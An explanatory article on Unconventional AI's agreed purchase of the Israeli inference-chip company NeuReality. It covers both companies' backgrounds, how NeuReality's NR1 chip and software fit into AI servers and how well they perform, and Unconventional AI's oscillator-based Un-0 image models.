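# Unconventional AI's acquisition of NeuReality

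## The deal and the two companies

Unconventional AI is a startup in Mountain View, California, that designs AI chips and wants to make them a thousand times more energy-efficient than today's. NeuReality is an Israeli company that makes chips and software for the servers that run AI models. On 26 October 2026, the two companies announced that Unconventional AI is buying NeuReality.

According to EconoTimes' *Planned Unconventional AI Deal Would Add Israeli Team to Production Effort* (2026), both boards have approved the agreement, and Unconventional AI aims to complete the purchase in the fourth quarter of 2026, subject to customary conditions, which usually include shareholder consent and regulatory clearance. Moshe Tanach, NeuReality's co-founder and chief executive, is expected to join Unconventional AI with the rest of the founding team, and the buyer says it intends to keep NeuReality's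 engineering presence in Israel. In the written announcement, the companies did not give a price or say how Unconventional AI would pay.

Nellis (2026), in the Reuters report *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*, described a cash-and-stock deal for an undisclosed sum. Naveen Rao, Unconventional AI's chief executive, told Nellis on the record that about 40 people will join and that NeuReality will stay in Israel.

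*Energy efficient chip co Unconventional AI buys Israel's NeuReality* (2026), published in the Israeli business daily Globes, cites market estimates of $150 million to $200 million for the deal but doesn't name who made them. The companies did not respond to Globes about the terms. The article also reports that some sales, marketing and finance employees will lose their jobs, which the companies' announcement did not mention, and that the 40 or so employees in Israel will join a similar number in California. If that is right, the purchase roughly doubles Unconventional AI's workforce, which is a lot for a company to absorb in its first year or so.

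Unconventional AI's acquisition of NeuReality had not closed in the latest reports. The Serbian news item *Unconventional AI kupuje NeuReality* (2026), from 3 November, describes the purchase in the present tense, and no news of a closing has followed. Unconventional AI aims to close the deal by 31 December 2026. Several headlines describe the company as "buying" NeuReality, but "agreed to buy" is the accurate wording until the deal closes.

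### Unconventional AI

Four people founded Unconventional AI in 2025. *Unconventional AI*, a profile by Lightspeed, one of its venture capital investors, lists Rao as chief executive, MeeLan Lee as vice president of engineering, and Michael Carbin and Sara Achour as co-founders.

Rao has sold two AI companies. The first, Nervana, designed AI processors. Intel bought it in 2016 for more than $400 million, and Rao stayed on to run Intel's AI products group until 2020. The second, MosaicML, made AI software. Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses, bought it in 2023 for $1.3 billion according to Nellis, or $1.4 billion according to SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos backs $475M seed round for chip startup Unconventional AI* (2025).

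The other three founders bring skills that an ordinary chip startup might not think to hire. Lightspeed's *Investing In Unconventional AI* (2025) describes Lee as having spent decades on analog circuit design at Google, Qualcomm and Intel. Achour, at Stanford, and Carbin, at MIT, study how to program unusual computing hardware, including analog devices and quantum systems. That expertise matters because the company plans to design AI models and chips to suit each other. Deutscher's *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (2026) reported the release of the company's first models in June 2026.

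The company launched publicly on 8 December 2025 with $475 million in seed funding, at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Seed funding is the first substantial money a startup takes from outside investors, and it is normally much less than this. NeuReality's seed round, in 2021, was $8 million. Lightspeed and Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm, led Unconventional AI's round. Sequoia, Lux Capital, DCVC and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos also took part, and Rao put in $10 million.

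Bezos's name has been linked to the company more closely than those of its other investors. The Hebrew version of the Globes story, *בכ-200 מיליון דולר* ("For about $200 million") by Gilead (2026), described Unconventional AI in its headline as "Jeff Bezos's chip company". *Компания, в которую инвестировал Безос, покупает израильскую NeuReality за $200 млн* (2026), from the Russian-language Israeli site NEWSru.co.il, more carefully called Bezos one of the company's investors.

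Rao runs Unconventional AI, and Bezos is one of its investors. If $475 million bought shares at a valuation of $4.5 billion, the round's investors together got about a tenth of the company (10.6% if the valuation includes the new money, 9.5% if it does not). Bezos holds an undisclosed part of that tenth, and the rest belongs to the two lead investors and several others.

### NeuReality

Moshe Tanach, Tzvika Shmueli and Yossi Kasus founded NeuReality in 2019 after long careers in chips, mostly at companies that sell to data centers. *NeuReality Emerges from Stealth with $8M Seed for AI Compute Infrastructure* (2021), the company's first public statement, carried by the trade site AIwire, lists their earlier jobs. Tanach had been a director of engineering at Marvell and Intel, and before that a research executive at DesignArt Networks, which Qualcomm later bought. Globes calls DesignArt Tanach's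 own startup, but NeuReality's statement does not. Shmueli had been a vice president at Mellanox, which made networking equipment for data centers, and at Habana Labs, an Israeli designer of AI chips. Kasus had led engineering teams at Mellanox and chip design at EZchip, which made processors for network traffic.

Their background in networking helps explain what they chose to build. Most AI chip startups at the time were designing accelerators, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic of AI models, while NeuReality worked on the rest of the server. Rao, who joined its board in 2021, said then that this "system-level approach" set the company apart from the many accelerator companies.

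NeuReality has offices in Caesarea and Tel Aviv and has always been small, but sources disagree on its headcount. Joshi's *Neureality Builds DPU for AI*, an analysis for the chip research firm TechInsights, gives 45 employees. Innovation Israel's *NeuReality Ltd*, an entry in an Israeli government directory, lists 80 in one field and 65 in another, presumably from different years. The company database Startupim (2026) lists 40, the same number that Rao expects to bring over. But Startupim last updated its page on the day of the announcement, so its figure may come from news of the deal. If 40 people do move over and others are laid off, as Globes reports, the total must be higher than 40.

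### What the chips do

NeuReality's business is inference, which means running a trained AI model to produce an output. Training is the earlier stage, in which the model learns from data. A company trains each version of a model once and then runs inference every time somebody uses it.

When someone sends a question to a chatbot, the request reaches a server through a network interface card (NIC), the board or chip that connects the server to the data-center network. The host processor, a general-purpose CPU of the same general kind as a laptop's, unpacks the message, turns the text into numbers and sends them to an accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU). The accelerator multiplies large tables of numbers to produce an output, the host processor turns that output back into text, and the reply leaves through the network card. When a model is too big for one server, the network cards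 also carry numbers between accelerators during the computation.

The two companies work on different parts of that chain. Joshi says NeuReality's NR1 chip removes the need for a CPU in the server and works directly with the accelerator. Unconventional AI wants to replace the accelerator. So they were never really competitors, and in principle one server could use both companies' work.

The replacement Unconventional AI has in mind is partly analog, while nearly all accelerators in use are digital. Digital accelerators store numbers as ones and zeros and change them in steps timed by a clock, a component that sets the pace for the whole chip. SiliconANGLE points out that a chip with a clock moves electricity between its circuits even when they have nothing to calculate.

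Analog computing represents numbers with continuously varying physical quantities, such as voltages, currents or the timing of signals. A digital chip adds two numbers by passing their bits through a network of transistors. An analog circuit can add them using very little energy by feeding two currents into the same wire, where the combined current is the sum.

Analog computers are hard to make precise. Heat, electrical noise and small differences between supposedly identical parts all change the answer, and the errors can build up as circuits get larger. This is a good part of why digital computers replaced them. Even Bornstein, Appenzeller and Raghuram (2025), making the case for Andreessen Horowitz's investment in *Investing in Unconventional*, concede that analog computers "have faced scaling challenges in the past".

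They argue that the approach is worth trying again because AI models are a special kind of workload. A model learns an approximation to a probability distribution. A GPU has to represent that distribution as a long list of numbers, which takes a lot of memory and arithmetic, whereas an analog chip might hold it directly in the physical state of its circuits. Rao makes a similar point from biology in an interview with The Register, excerpted in Briefly's *Unconventional AI scores $475M to tackle AI's energy problem*: "Natural learning systems never used numerics." Both are arguments that the approach could work, but Unconventional AI has not reported reaching its efficiency target.

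The company also plans to use digital circuits. In job postings that SiliconANGLE read in December 2025, it described a system-on-chip, which puts several kinds of processor on one piece of silicon. These would include a CPU and mixed-signal circuits, which combine analog and digital parts.

### Designing chips without a factory

A modern chip factory, or "fab", costs billions of dollars, far more than either company has raised, so companies of this size design chips and pay somebody else to make them. The industry calls such companies "fabless".

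In outline, engineers write a detailed description of the circuits in a specialised language and license ready-made blocks from other firms for the parts they do not want to design themselves. Unconventional AI's postings mention such third-party blocks. Software and layout engineers turn the description into a geometric plan of every layer of the chip. The company sends that plan to a foundry, a factory that manufactures other companies' designs. The largest is TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry prints the circuits onto silicon wafers and returns finished chips months later.

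The engineers then find out what they got wrong. Fixing a fault in silicon can require a corrected design, another payment to the foundry and months more of waiting, while a software fault can sometimes be fixed in an afternoon. For this reason, companies usually begin with test chips, small batches made only to check a design. Once a real product works, they send early units to customers to try, which the industry calls sampling, and only then pay for volume production. NeuReality was sampling the NR1 when Joshi wrote about it.

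Unconventional AI is early in this process, with one test chip made and a second nearly done. It plans to redesign computation from the circuit level up, according to TBPN Digest's *Naveen Rao's Unconventional AI raises $475M seed to build 1000x more efficient* (2025). An unproven kind of circuit will probably take several attempts to get right, and the company has to pay for each one, which may partly explain the large seed round.

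### Why energy limits AI computing

A data center can draw only as much power as its grid connection and its own generators supply, and adding more takes years. The number of answers it can produce each second is its power in watts divided by the energy in joules that each answer takes, so when the power cannot grow, the only way to get more answers is to use less energy on each. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in its September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, that the biggest operating site, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. Lightspeed writes that Nvidia's latest GPUs use over a kilowatt each, so even Colossus 2 could run fewer than 946,000 of them, and fewer still because host processors, memory and network cards also need power. Rao and Bornstein (2025), in *The 80-Year Bet*, say that data centers consume 4% of the US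 energy grid. Lightspeed also cites projections that energy supply will constrain computing within three to four years, but it does not say whose they are, and it has a financial interest in the answer. In the University of Ottawa's *Building brain-inspired semiconductor chips for smarter, greener data centres*, the engineer Chang-Hyun Kim, who has no evident stake in Unconventional AI, describes a problem in the chips too. He says conventional computers lose a great deal of time and energy moving data between memory and processor, which specialists call the memory wall.

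## How NeuReality's chips and software serve AI models

### One request through an ordinary server

The host processor in an AI server does a lot more than turn words into numbers and back. Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, describe its work for a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. A question goes through the machine roughly like this:

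1. The question arrives through the network card.
2. The host processor splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up the number that stands for each. This step is tokenization, and it takes longer the longer the text is.
3. Scheduling software on the host processor puts the question into a batch with other people's, because a GPU works most efficiently on many requests at once.
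4. The host processor tells the GPU to start. The GPU works through the whole question and produces the first token of the answer. It keeps its intermediate results in memory, in a store that engineers call the KV cache, so that it does not have to work them out again.
5. For every further token, the host processor checks whether the answer is finished, updates the batch and starts the GPU again. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 of these rounds.
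6. The answer goes back to the user as text.

The GPU can be idle at step 2, when it has no work yet, and in every round of step 5. When several GPUs share one model, they have to exchange partial results before any can continue, so if the host processor starts one GPU late, all the others wait for it.

Long conversations lengthen the wait for the first token. An AI agent resends its entire history at every turn. The GPU has most of that history cached and only has to process a few hundred new tokens, but the host processor has to tokenize the whole history again. Chung and colleagues found that with long histories and large batches, tokenization took up to about 80% of the time before the first token appeared.

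The waits between tokens are short, but they add up, and their length depends on what else the host processor is doing. *Blink* (Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a file-compression program ran on a server's host processor while the server's Nvidia H100 GPU ran an LLM. The LLM's output fell from 7,475 tokens a second to 1,961, although the compression program did not use the GPU.

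Adding CPU cores, which cost far less than GPUs, fixes some of this. A modern CPU contains many cores, each of which can run its own program, and cloud customers often rent too few. When Chung and colleagues went from barely enough cores to plenty, without adding GPUs, the first token arrived between 1.47 and 7.11 times sooner, depending on the model and the number of GPUs. So a company that wants to replace the host processor has the harder task of beating a server with enough cores.

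Images and speech load the host processor differently from LLMs. A photograph usually arrives as a compressed JPEG file. The host decompresses it, resizes it, crops it and rescales its colour values, and then the model processes it once to produce an answer. Nearly all of the host's work is preparing and moving data. With an LLM, the host has little data to move but must make decisions at every token. Siavashi and colleagues call the first kind of work the data path and the second the control path, and they argue that LLMs have moved the bottleneck from data to control. NeuReality planned its first chip around 2020, before that happened.

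### What an idle accelerator costs

Keeping an accelerator better supplied with work can lower the cost of each request, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an accelerator costs its owner $1.44 an hour whether or not it is working, and handles 100 requests a second while it is busy. If it is busy 40% of the time, it averages 40 requests a second, or 144,000 an hour, at an accelerator cost of $10 per million requests. If a better supply of work keeps it busy 80% of the time, it handles 288,000 an hour, and the cost falls to $5 per million.

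Energy use falls by less, because a busy chip draws more power than an idle one. For example, a chip might draw 400 watts when busy and 100 watts when idle.

| | Busy 40% of the time | Busy 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | 40 | 80 |
| Accelerator cost per million requests | $10 | $5 |
| Average power | 0.4 × 400 + 0.6 × 100 = 220 W | 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 100 = 340 W |
| Energy per request | 220 ÷ 40 = 5.5 J | 340 ÷ 80 = 4.25 J |

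The energy per request drops by 23%. Feeding the accelerator better cuts the energy it uses while waiting, from 1.5 joules per request to 0.25, but each request still takes 4 joules of computing.

How much energy a real system saves depends on how much power the chip draws while waiting compared with while busy. The saving would be zero if the chip drew no power while waiting, and half if it drew full power. The example also leaves out the host processor's power, which NeuReality wants to cut as well.

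### The same request through the NR1

NeuReality's NR1 combines a small host processor, a network card and a set of specialised circuits on one chip. The company has called it a "network addressable processing unit", meaning that other machines can send work to it directly over the network. More recently, the company has called it an "AI-CPU". The Next Platform's *NeuReality Wants Its NR2 To Be Your Arm CPU For AI* and AIwire's *NeuReality Launches Accelerator-Agnostic NR1 Chip for AI Inference at Scale* (2025) list the chip's main parts.

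| Part of the NR1 | What it does | What does this in an ordinary server |
|---|---|---|
| Network engine ("AI-over-Fabric") with two 100 Gb/s ports | Receives requests, sends answers, encrypts and decrypts traffic | A separate network card, with networking software on the host processor |
| "AI-Hypervisor" | Moves data between the other parts and decides which job goes next | Scheduling software and drivers on the host processor |
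| Four video and JPEG decoders | Decompress pictures and video | Usually the host processor |
| Sixteen general-purpose and sixteen audio signal processors | Resize images, clean up sound, prepare other data | The host processor |
| Eight Arm Neoverse N1 cores | Run the Linux operating system and management software | The host processor |
| 160 GB of memory, at 256 GB/s | Holds data between steps | The server's main memory |

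The design works best when processing an input such as a photograph. The network engine receives the picture through a 100-gigabit port and puts it in the chip's memory. The AI-Hypervisor, a hardware circuit despite its name, passes it to an idle JPEG decoder and then to the signal processors for resizing and cropping. When the accelerator has capacity, the AI-Hypervisor sends it the picture over PCIe, the standard connection between a server and its add-in cards. The result comes back the same way and leaves through the network engine. The Arm cores keep the system running, but Tanach told The Next Platform that the company had moved most of the data path off them.

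When NeuReality says it has removed the CPU, it means the large, separate one. The NR1 has eight CPU cores of its own. According to Joshi, these cores no longer have to handle video decoding, image processing, job scheduling or the accelerator's work queue. Specialised circuits do these jobs faster and with less power than software on a general-purpose core, and other running programs do not slow them down.

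LLM queries benefit less from the chip than image queries do, because text needs no JPEG decoder and a prompt is much smaller than a picture. The remaining work is the loop that runs once per token. According to *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a progress report on the NR1 published by CORDIS, the European Union's research portal, NeuReality ran LLMs by adding vLLM to its software. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving LLMs, and its scheduler normally runs on the host processor. On an NR1, it presumably runs on the Arm cores, of which there are only eight. The Next Platform called the chip's memory small too, but noted that inference jobs were also small when NeuReality planned the chip.

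### From a prototype server to an operating system

NeuReality has shown four main products since 2021, and each depends less than the one before on customers replacing their servers.

| Product | Published specifications | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| NR1-P server (2021) | Sixteen Xilinx Versal cards in one chassis | Prototype, shown to customers |
| NR1 chip, card and server (2023) | 7-nanometre chip, eight Arm cores, two 100 Gb/s ports | Sampled, then offered for sale; pilots with named customers |
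| NR2 AI-SuperNIC (2025) | 1.6 Tb/s, delay under 500 nanoseconds, 2.5 W per 100 Gb/s | Announced; still in development in January 2026 |
| NR-NEXUS software (2026) | Runs with any CPU, GPU or network card | In trials with unnamed customers from March 2026 |

NeuReality (2021) announced the **NR1-P**, a prototype built on Xilinx's Versal cards, in May 2021. These cards carry programmable chips, whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Programmable chips are slower and more expensive than chips made for one purpose, but they let NeuReality and its customers test the design without paying a foundry to make a chip. The NR1-P also ran the AI models on its own cards, whereas the NR1 leaves that to another company's accelerator. With this change, NeuReality stopped trying to compete with GPUs and set out to sell a product that works alongside them.

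Mah (2023) reported in *First Server-on-a-Chip for AI Systems Moves to Production* that NeuReality sent the finished design of its NR1 chip to TSMC in September 2023. The company launched the product that November and had the first chips working in early 2024. Customers could get the NR1 on an add-in card, the NR1-M, or in a complete server, the NR1-S, which holds several of those cards and accelerators. In June 2024, NeuReality said the server was commercially available. A version released in May 2025 came with popular open models such as Llama and Mistral already installed, and NeuReality said customers could have it running in under 30 minutes.

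It is hard to tell how many NR1s the company sold, because neither the May 2025 announcement nor the CORDIS report gives unit numbers or revenue. The announcement described the server as "already deployed with cloud and financial services customers". For the year to June 2025, the CORDIS report lists proof-of-concept deployments at the cloud provider Cirrascale, the financial company Fidelity, and Rebellions, so the "deployed" customers may well be the same ones running trials.

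**NR2.** In 2025, Tanach described the second-generation NR2 to The Next Platform as a much larger host processor with up to 128 newer Arm cores, which would have addressed the NR1's main weakness for LLMs. That September, NeuReality split the design into separate networking and computing chips, with the networking chip, called the AI-SuperNIC, to come first. It planned to supply the AI-SuperNIC to selected customers in the second half of 2026 and mass-produce it in 2027. According to Wang (2025), in *Can NeuReality AI-SuperNIC Deliver the Speed AI Systems Need?*, the 128-core processor would follow later.

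The AI-SuperNIC addresses a different delay, which occurs when accelerators wait for partial results from accelerators in other servers. Often, numbers from all the accelerators must be added up and the total sent to each of them. An ordinary network card only carries the numbers, but the AI-SuperNIC is supposed to do some of the adding as the data passes through, which would reduce both the accelerators' work and the network traffic. It also follows the open Ultra Ethernet standard so that it can work with other companies' equipment.

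The AI-SuperNIC's target speed is 1.6 terabits a second. *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC* (Burstein, 2025) gives half that, 800 gigabits a second, for Nvidia's card of that year. Tanach said in January 2026 that competing cards took more than a microsecond to pass data on and that the AI-SuperNIC would take less than half that (Nenni, 2026, *CEO Interview with Moshe Tanach of NeuReality*). He also said it would use 2.5 watts per 100 gigabits, which comes to about 40 watts at full speed. The AI-SuperNIC figures are all design targets, as NeuReality was still developing the card. It planned to reach volume production in 2027, by which time Nvidia could have a faster card too.

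In March 2026, NeuReality introduced **NR-NEXUS**, software that it calls an inference operating system. It runs on top of the servers' own operating systems, rather than replacing Linux, and decides which machine handles each request, across a whole data center if necessary.

One of NEXUS's jobs is to split a request into two phases. According to NVIDIA, reading the question takes a lot of arithmetic, while generating the answer depends mostly on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. A data center with two kinds of accelerator can run each phase on the kind that suits it. But the KV cache then has to move quickly from one machine to the other, and the work has to go to machines that are free, or the time saved is lost to waiting. Creative Collaboration's *NeuReality appoints ex-Google AI director as adviser* (2026) reports that NEXUS divides work in this way across mixed hardware.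 The intended buyers are smaller cloud companies, businesses that run their own models, and chip companies that have an accelerator but no complete software for it.

NeuReality had always written software for its chips. Before NEXUS, customers used its Inference Serving Stack and networking stack with the NR1. In 2026, the software stopped requiring a NeuReality chip. Announcing the NR1 in 2023, Tanach had said the reason to build the chip was that "function for function, hardware runs faster" than software. NEXUS lacks that advantage, but customers can try it on servers they already own, and NeuReality can correct mistakes without having a new chip manufactured. NeuReality hired a former Google product leader as an adviser that month to help sell NEXUS.

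NeuReality kept chips in its product line. The NEXUS announcement listed the NR1 and the AI-SuperNIC, and Gilead reported that Unconventional AI wants both the networking processors and the operating system for developing its own chips.

### How well the NR1 performs

NeuReality ran most of the published tests itself, and the rest with business partners.

| Date | Workload | NeuReality system | Compared with | Reported result |
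|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AI service over a network | NR1-P prototype | Nvidia systems with CPU hosts | Total cost more than halved |
| May 2024 | Image recognition (ResNet-50) | NR1-S with Qualcomm AI 100 Ultra | CPU hosts with Nvidia GPUs | 13 to 15 times better cost and energy efficiency |
| May 2024 | Speech recognition (Wav2Vec2) | Ten NR1-M cards, ten Qualcomm AI 100 Ultra | CPU hosts with Nvidia GPUs | 5 cents instead of 43 per million seconds of audio |
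| May 2024 | Working out what a chatbot user wants (RoBERTa) | NR1-S with sixteen Qualcomm AI 100 Ultra | CPU host with Nvidia L40S | 5 to 6 times better cost and energy efficiency |
| By May 2025 | Generative AI model, not named | NR1 server | x86 CPU host, same accelerator | Up to 6.5 times the tokens for the same cost and power |
| By June 2025 | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | NR1 system at Cirrascale | CPU host | Over 60% higher performance |

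When NeuReality sent the NR1 to the factory in 2023, it said the chip had shown ten times the performance of conventional systems at the same cost, according to Techtime's *NeuReality’s New Performance Results*, a collection of the company's announcements. This older claim warrants particular caution because TSMC had not made the chip yet. NeuReality's engineers later described their tests of May 2024 as the first on real silicon, so the tenfold figure must have come from a prototype or a simulation.

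*Knocking Down AI Inference Cost and Energy Barriers* (Khermosh and Avital, 2024) describes the 2024 tests in detail. Khermosh was NeuReality's chief technology officer, and Avital ran its research and development. Client machines sent a constant stream of images over a network, and the engineers measured how many the server could process per second, per dollar and per watt. They tested the model alone, using images the clients had already prepared, and then the whole process, starting from JPEG files.

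The main problem with these results is that NeuReality's system differed from the systems it beat in both its host processor and its accelerators, which were Qualcomm's rather than Nvidia's. Qualcomm's AI 100 Ultra is built only for inference and is rated at 150 watts (Qualcomm, 2023), while Nvidia's L40S and H100 are GPUs that can also train models and draw several hundred watts each. A server full of Qualcomm cards might have used much less energy on these small models with any host processor. Measuring the NR1's contribution would require comparing it with a CPU host running the same Qualcomm cards. Khermosh and Avital's equipment list does include such a server, with eight AI 100 Pro cards, but the savings that NeuReality advertised are all against Nvidia systems.

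One measurement avoids this problem because it compares Nvidia servers with each other. One L40S GPU processed 40,000 images a second. Eight should have processed 320,000 but reached only 190,000, or 59%, and did worse when the server also had to decode JPEG files. This is good evidence that the rest of the server was limiting the GPUs. According to the CORDIS report, NR1 cards avoided this loss, with one card processing 22,000 images a second and ten processing 220,000.

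But it is evidence about images. ResNet-50 normally takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which is about 150 kilobytes uncompressed. Eight GPUs at full speed would need 48 gigabytes of pictures a second. In the test where Siavashi and colleagues slowed down a server with a compression program, the GPU received seven prompts a second of about 1,000 tokens each, or about 30 kilobytes of text a second. A chip that is very good at moving data has almost nothing to move in that case. In 2024, NeuReality said it expected comparable results for LLMs because they run on the same kind of server, but the difference in data makes that a weak argument.

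The precise figures make the speech result look more certain than it is. Khermosh and Avital write that they used "extrapolations and measurements" for speech and language, but they don't say which figures were extrapolated and which were measured. Going from 43 cents to 5 is a nearly ninefold saving, yet for the same speech model they also report 3.2 times the performance per dollar of an L40S server. The two comparisons may use different Nvidia servers or count different costs.

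NeuReality gave three different figures for LLMs in 2025. Performance was over 60% higher in the Cirrascale test. Tanach told The Next Platform that running LLMs cost a half to a third as much. NeuReality also advertised up to 6.5 times as many tokens for the same cost and power. AIwire reported that this comparison used the same model and accelerator on both sides.

These figures could all be true of different setups, since the first is about speed and the others also include cost. If the 60% and the 6.5 times described the same system, the NR1 system would be 1.6 times as fast, so it would also have to cost about a quarter as much and use about a quarter of the power. With identical accelerators on both sides, that is only possible if the ordinary host accounted for most of the server's price and electricity use. That might be true of a server with a few cheap, low-power accelerators, but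 not of one full of top Nvidia GPUs. The 60% is the most believable of the three figures because the model and location are given, and Cirrascale and Qualcomm took part. However, both companies are NeuReality's partners, and the report does not give the number of CPU cores in the other system. If it had too few, buying a few more would have provided some of the same speedup.

The best independent support for NeuReality's basic idea comes from Blink, a system built by Siavashi and colleagues at KTH and RISE in Stockholm. Blink takes the host processor out of the token-by-token loop. A programmable network card receives requests and writes them straight into the GPU's memory, and a small program that stays on the GPU schedules them. The researchers compared Blink with three widely used serving systems, including vLLM, on four models. With nothing else running on the host, Blink generated tokens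 up to 2.1 times as fast and used up to 48.6% less energy per token.

Those are best cases, but they make a 60% gain from replacing the host look reasonable, and they suggest that NeuReality was right about where accelerators lose time. They are less encouraging for the NR1 as a product, because the Stockholm group got its results with a programmable network card and new software, without a new host chip.

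## How Unconventional AI computes with coupled oscillators

The accelerator that Unconventional AI has in mind is a circuit whose physical behaviour does the calculation.

### How a physical system can compute

A dynamical system is a set of quantities that change over time according to fixed rules. A marble on a surface with two dips is a simple example. The marble rolls into the dip on the side where it is released. The starting position is the input, and the dip where the marble stops is the answer. The input can also be a force. Someone could tilt the surface, drop the marble anywhere, and read the direction of the tilt from where it stops.

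Almost any physical parts can be used to compute. In *Machine Learning with Dynamics*, a post on the company's blog, Bull and Achour (2026) use gyroscopes, springs and rods to classify handwritten digits, though they concede that there is no particular reason these would make a good computer. The difficulty is adjusting the parts until each input leads to the right answer.

### The Kuramoto equation

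Unconventional AI chose oscillators for its first models. An oscillator repeats a cycle, and its phase is the point it has reached in that cycle, measured as an angle. The company's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) compares oscillators to metronomes. Two metronomes on the same table push each other slightly through the tabletop and eventually tick in step or in opposition.

The physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto published a simple equation for this behaviour in 1975. The company uses it in this form:

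dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

- θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, and dθᵢ/dt is how fast that phase changes.
- ωᵢ is its natural frequency, the speed at which it would turn if nothing else affected it.
- Kᵢⱼ is the coupling strength, which says how strongly oscillator j pulls oscillator i.
- Σⱼ means adding up the pulls from all N oscillators in the system.

The sine makes each pull depend on how far apart two phases are. The pull is zero when the phases match, strongest when they are a quarter of a cycle apart, and zero again at half a cycle. A positive coupling draws two phases together, and a negative one drives them apart.

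Researchers use equations of this kind to describe many systems, including flashing fireflies, power grids, superconducting junctions and brain activity, according to the survey *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026). This range is useful to a chip company because many different circuits could in principle run the same model.

### Two oscillators, worked through

With two oscillators and the same coupling K in both directions, the equation becomes a pair:

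dθ₁/dt = ω₁ + K sin(θ₂ − θ₁)

dθ₂/dt = ω₂ + K sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives an equation for the phase difference alone. Writing φ for θ₁ − θ₂:

dφ/dt = (ω₁ − ω₂) − 2K sin φ

The difference stops changing when the right-hand side is zero. If the first oscillator is naturally faster by 1 radian per unit of time, the pair can lock together only if sin φ = 1/(2K) has a solution, which requires K to be at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

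| Coupling K | Condition for standing still | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sin φ = 0.5 | The difference settles at 30° |
| −1 | sin φ = −0.5 | The difference settles at 210° |
| 0.25 | sin φ = 2, which is impossible | The faster oscillator keeps lapping the slower one |

Each of the first two conditions also has an unstable solution, at 150° for K = 1 and 330° for K = −1. The pair would stay there only if it started there exactly, like a marble balanced on a hilltop. For K = 0.25, the coupling alternately slows and speeds up the drift but cannot stop it. One lap takes about 7.3 units of time, versus 6.3 without coupling.

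This pair already computes something, since its final phase difference shows whether K was positive or negative. It also loses information about where it started, because with K = 1 almost every starting position leads to 30°. An image generator needs different random starts to produce different pictures, so its oscillators must either have many possible resting states or stop before they fully settle.

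Larger groups of oscillators have to compromise between competing pulls. Take three oscillators with equal frequencies and a coupling of −1 between each pair. The coupling pushes each pair towards opposite phases, but three phases cannot all be opposite one another, so they settle 120° apart. Physicists describe this as moving downhill in energy, and here the energy is the sum of the cosines of the three phase differences. At 120° apart, it is 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5. If two phases matched and the third were opposite, it would be higher, at 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Engineers have used oscillator circuits for years to find good compromises in problems such as dividing a network into two groups.

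### How training sets the couplings

The pair above can be trained by hand. Suppose the target phase difference is 20°, but the pair settles at 30° when K = 1. Raising K to 1.1 reduces the difference to about 27°, so K should go up. Repeating the adjustment leads to K ≈ 1.46, which gives 20°.

No simple formula predicts where a large network of oscillators will settle, so engineers simulate it on ordinary computers in many small time steps. They compare the final state with the one they wanted, then work backwards through the steps to calculate how a small change in each coupling would have altered the result. This method, backpropagation, is also used to train ordinary neural networks. The engineers correct the couplings slightly and repeat the process many times. Unconventional AI plans to then run the trained system physically on a chip.

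Many modern image generators learn from the whole route between noise and picture. In one common method, flow matching, the trainer draws a straight line from a random starting point to a real image and teaches the network to follow it. An ordinary network is flexible enough to do that, but coupled oscillators are not, because every pull between them has to be a sine of a phase difference. In *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics*, written at Stanford with Sara Achour, Wang (2026) compared training on the whole route with training on the end state alone, using small two-dimensional problems. Training on the end state alone worked better for every type of physical system tested.

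For images, Wang used a second neural network, a discriminator, that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. The discriminator receives only the final state of the oscillators, and its feedback passes back through the simulated physics to the couplings. The trained oscillators took an indirect path that nobody had prescribed, first moving towards average pixel values and then spreading out into distinct shapes.

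In contrastive training, the trainer runs the system once freely and once while nudging it towards the wanted answer, then adjusts the couplings according to the difference between the two runs. This could suit a physical chip, which cannot run backwards, because the method doesn't require working backwards through time. *Contrastive learning in tunable dynamical systems* (2026) tested the method on networks of 30 and 100 Kuramoto oscillators, with an average of four or five neighbours each. These networks are much smaller than the ones Unconventional AI trained by simulation.

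### How Un-0 makes a picture

Unconventional AI released Un-0 on 25 June 2026 with its trained parameters and code. It comes in six sizes, according to SiliconANGLE, from 1,024 to 16,384 simulated oscillators. The company trained it on two standard collections of small pictures: CIFAR-10, with ten classes at 32 by 32 pixels, and a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64. A picture takes four steps:

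1. The user chooses a class, such as "jellyfish". The choice selects a set of one-way couplings from a small group of conditioning oscillators to the main pool.
2. The oscillators in the main pool start at random phases, which is why the same class gives a different picture each time.
3. All the phases change according to the Kuramoto equation for a fixed time, while the conditioning group pulls the main pool towards patterns that suit the class.
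4. The program reads the phases, and a decoder, which is a small conventional neural network, turns them into coloured pixels.

Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* describes the conditioning oscillators as a control group joined to the rest by preset connections. The company's diagram shows more specifically that the couplings depend on the class. Switching the class from jellyfish to volcanoes means loading different numbers in software, but on a chip it would require reprogramming physical connections.

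Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this objection to Un-0 in *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* and tried a different design. They kept the couplings between oscillators the same for every class and gave each oscillator one extra pull towards a fixed reference phase. Only the strengths of these pulls depend on the class, so switching class in a system of 4,096 oscillators means changing 4,096 numbers.

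Un-0 accepts only class labels, so it cannot generate an image from a written description, such as an astronaut riding a horse on the moon.

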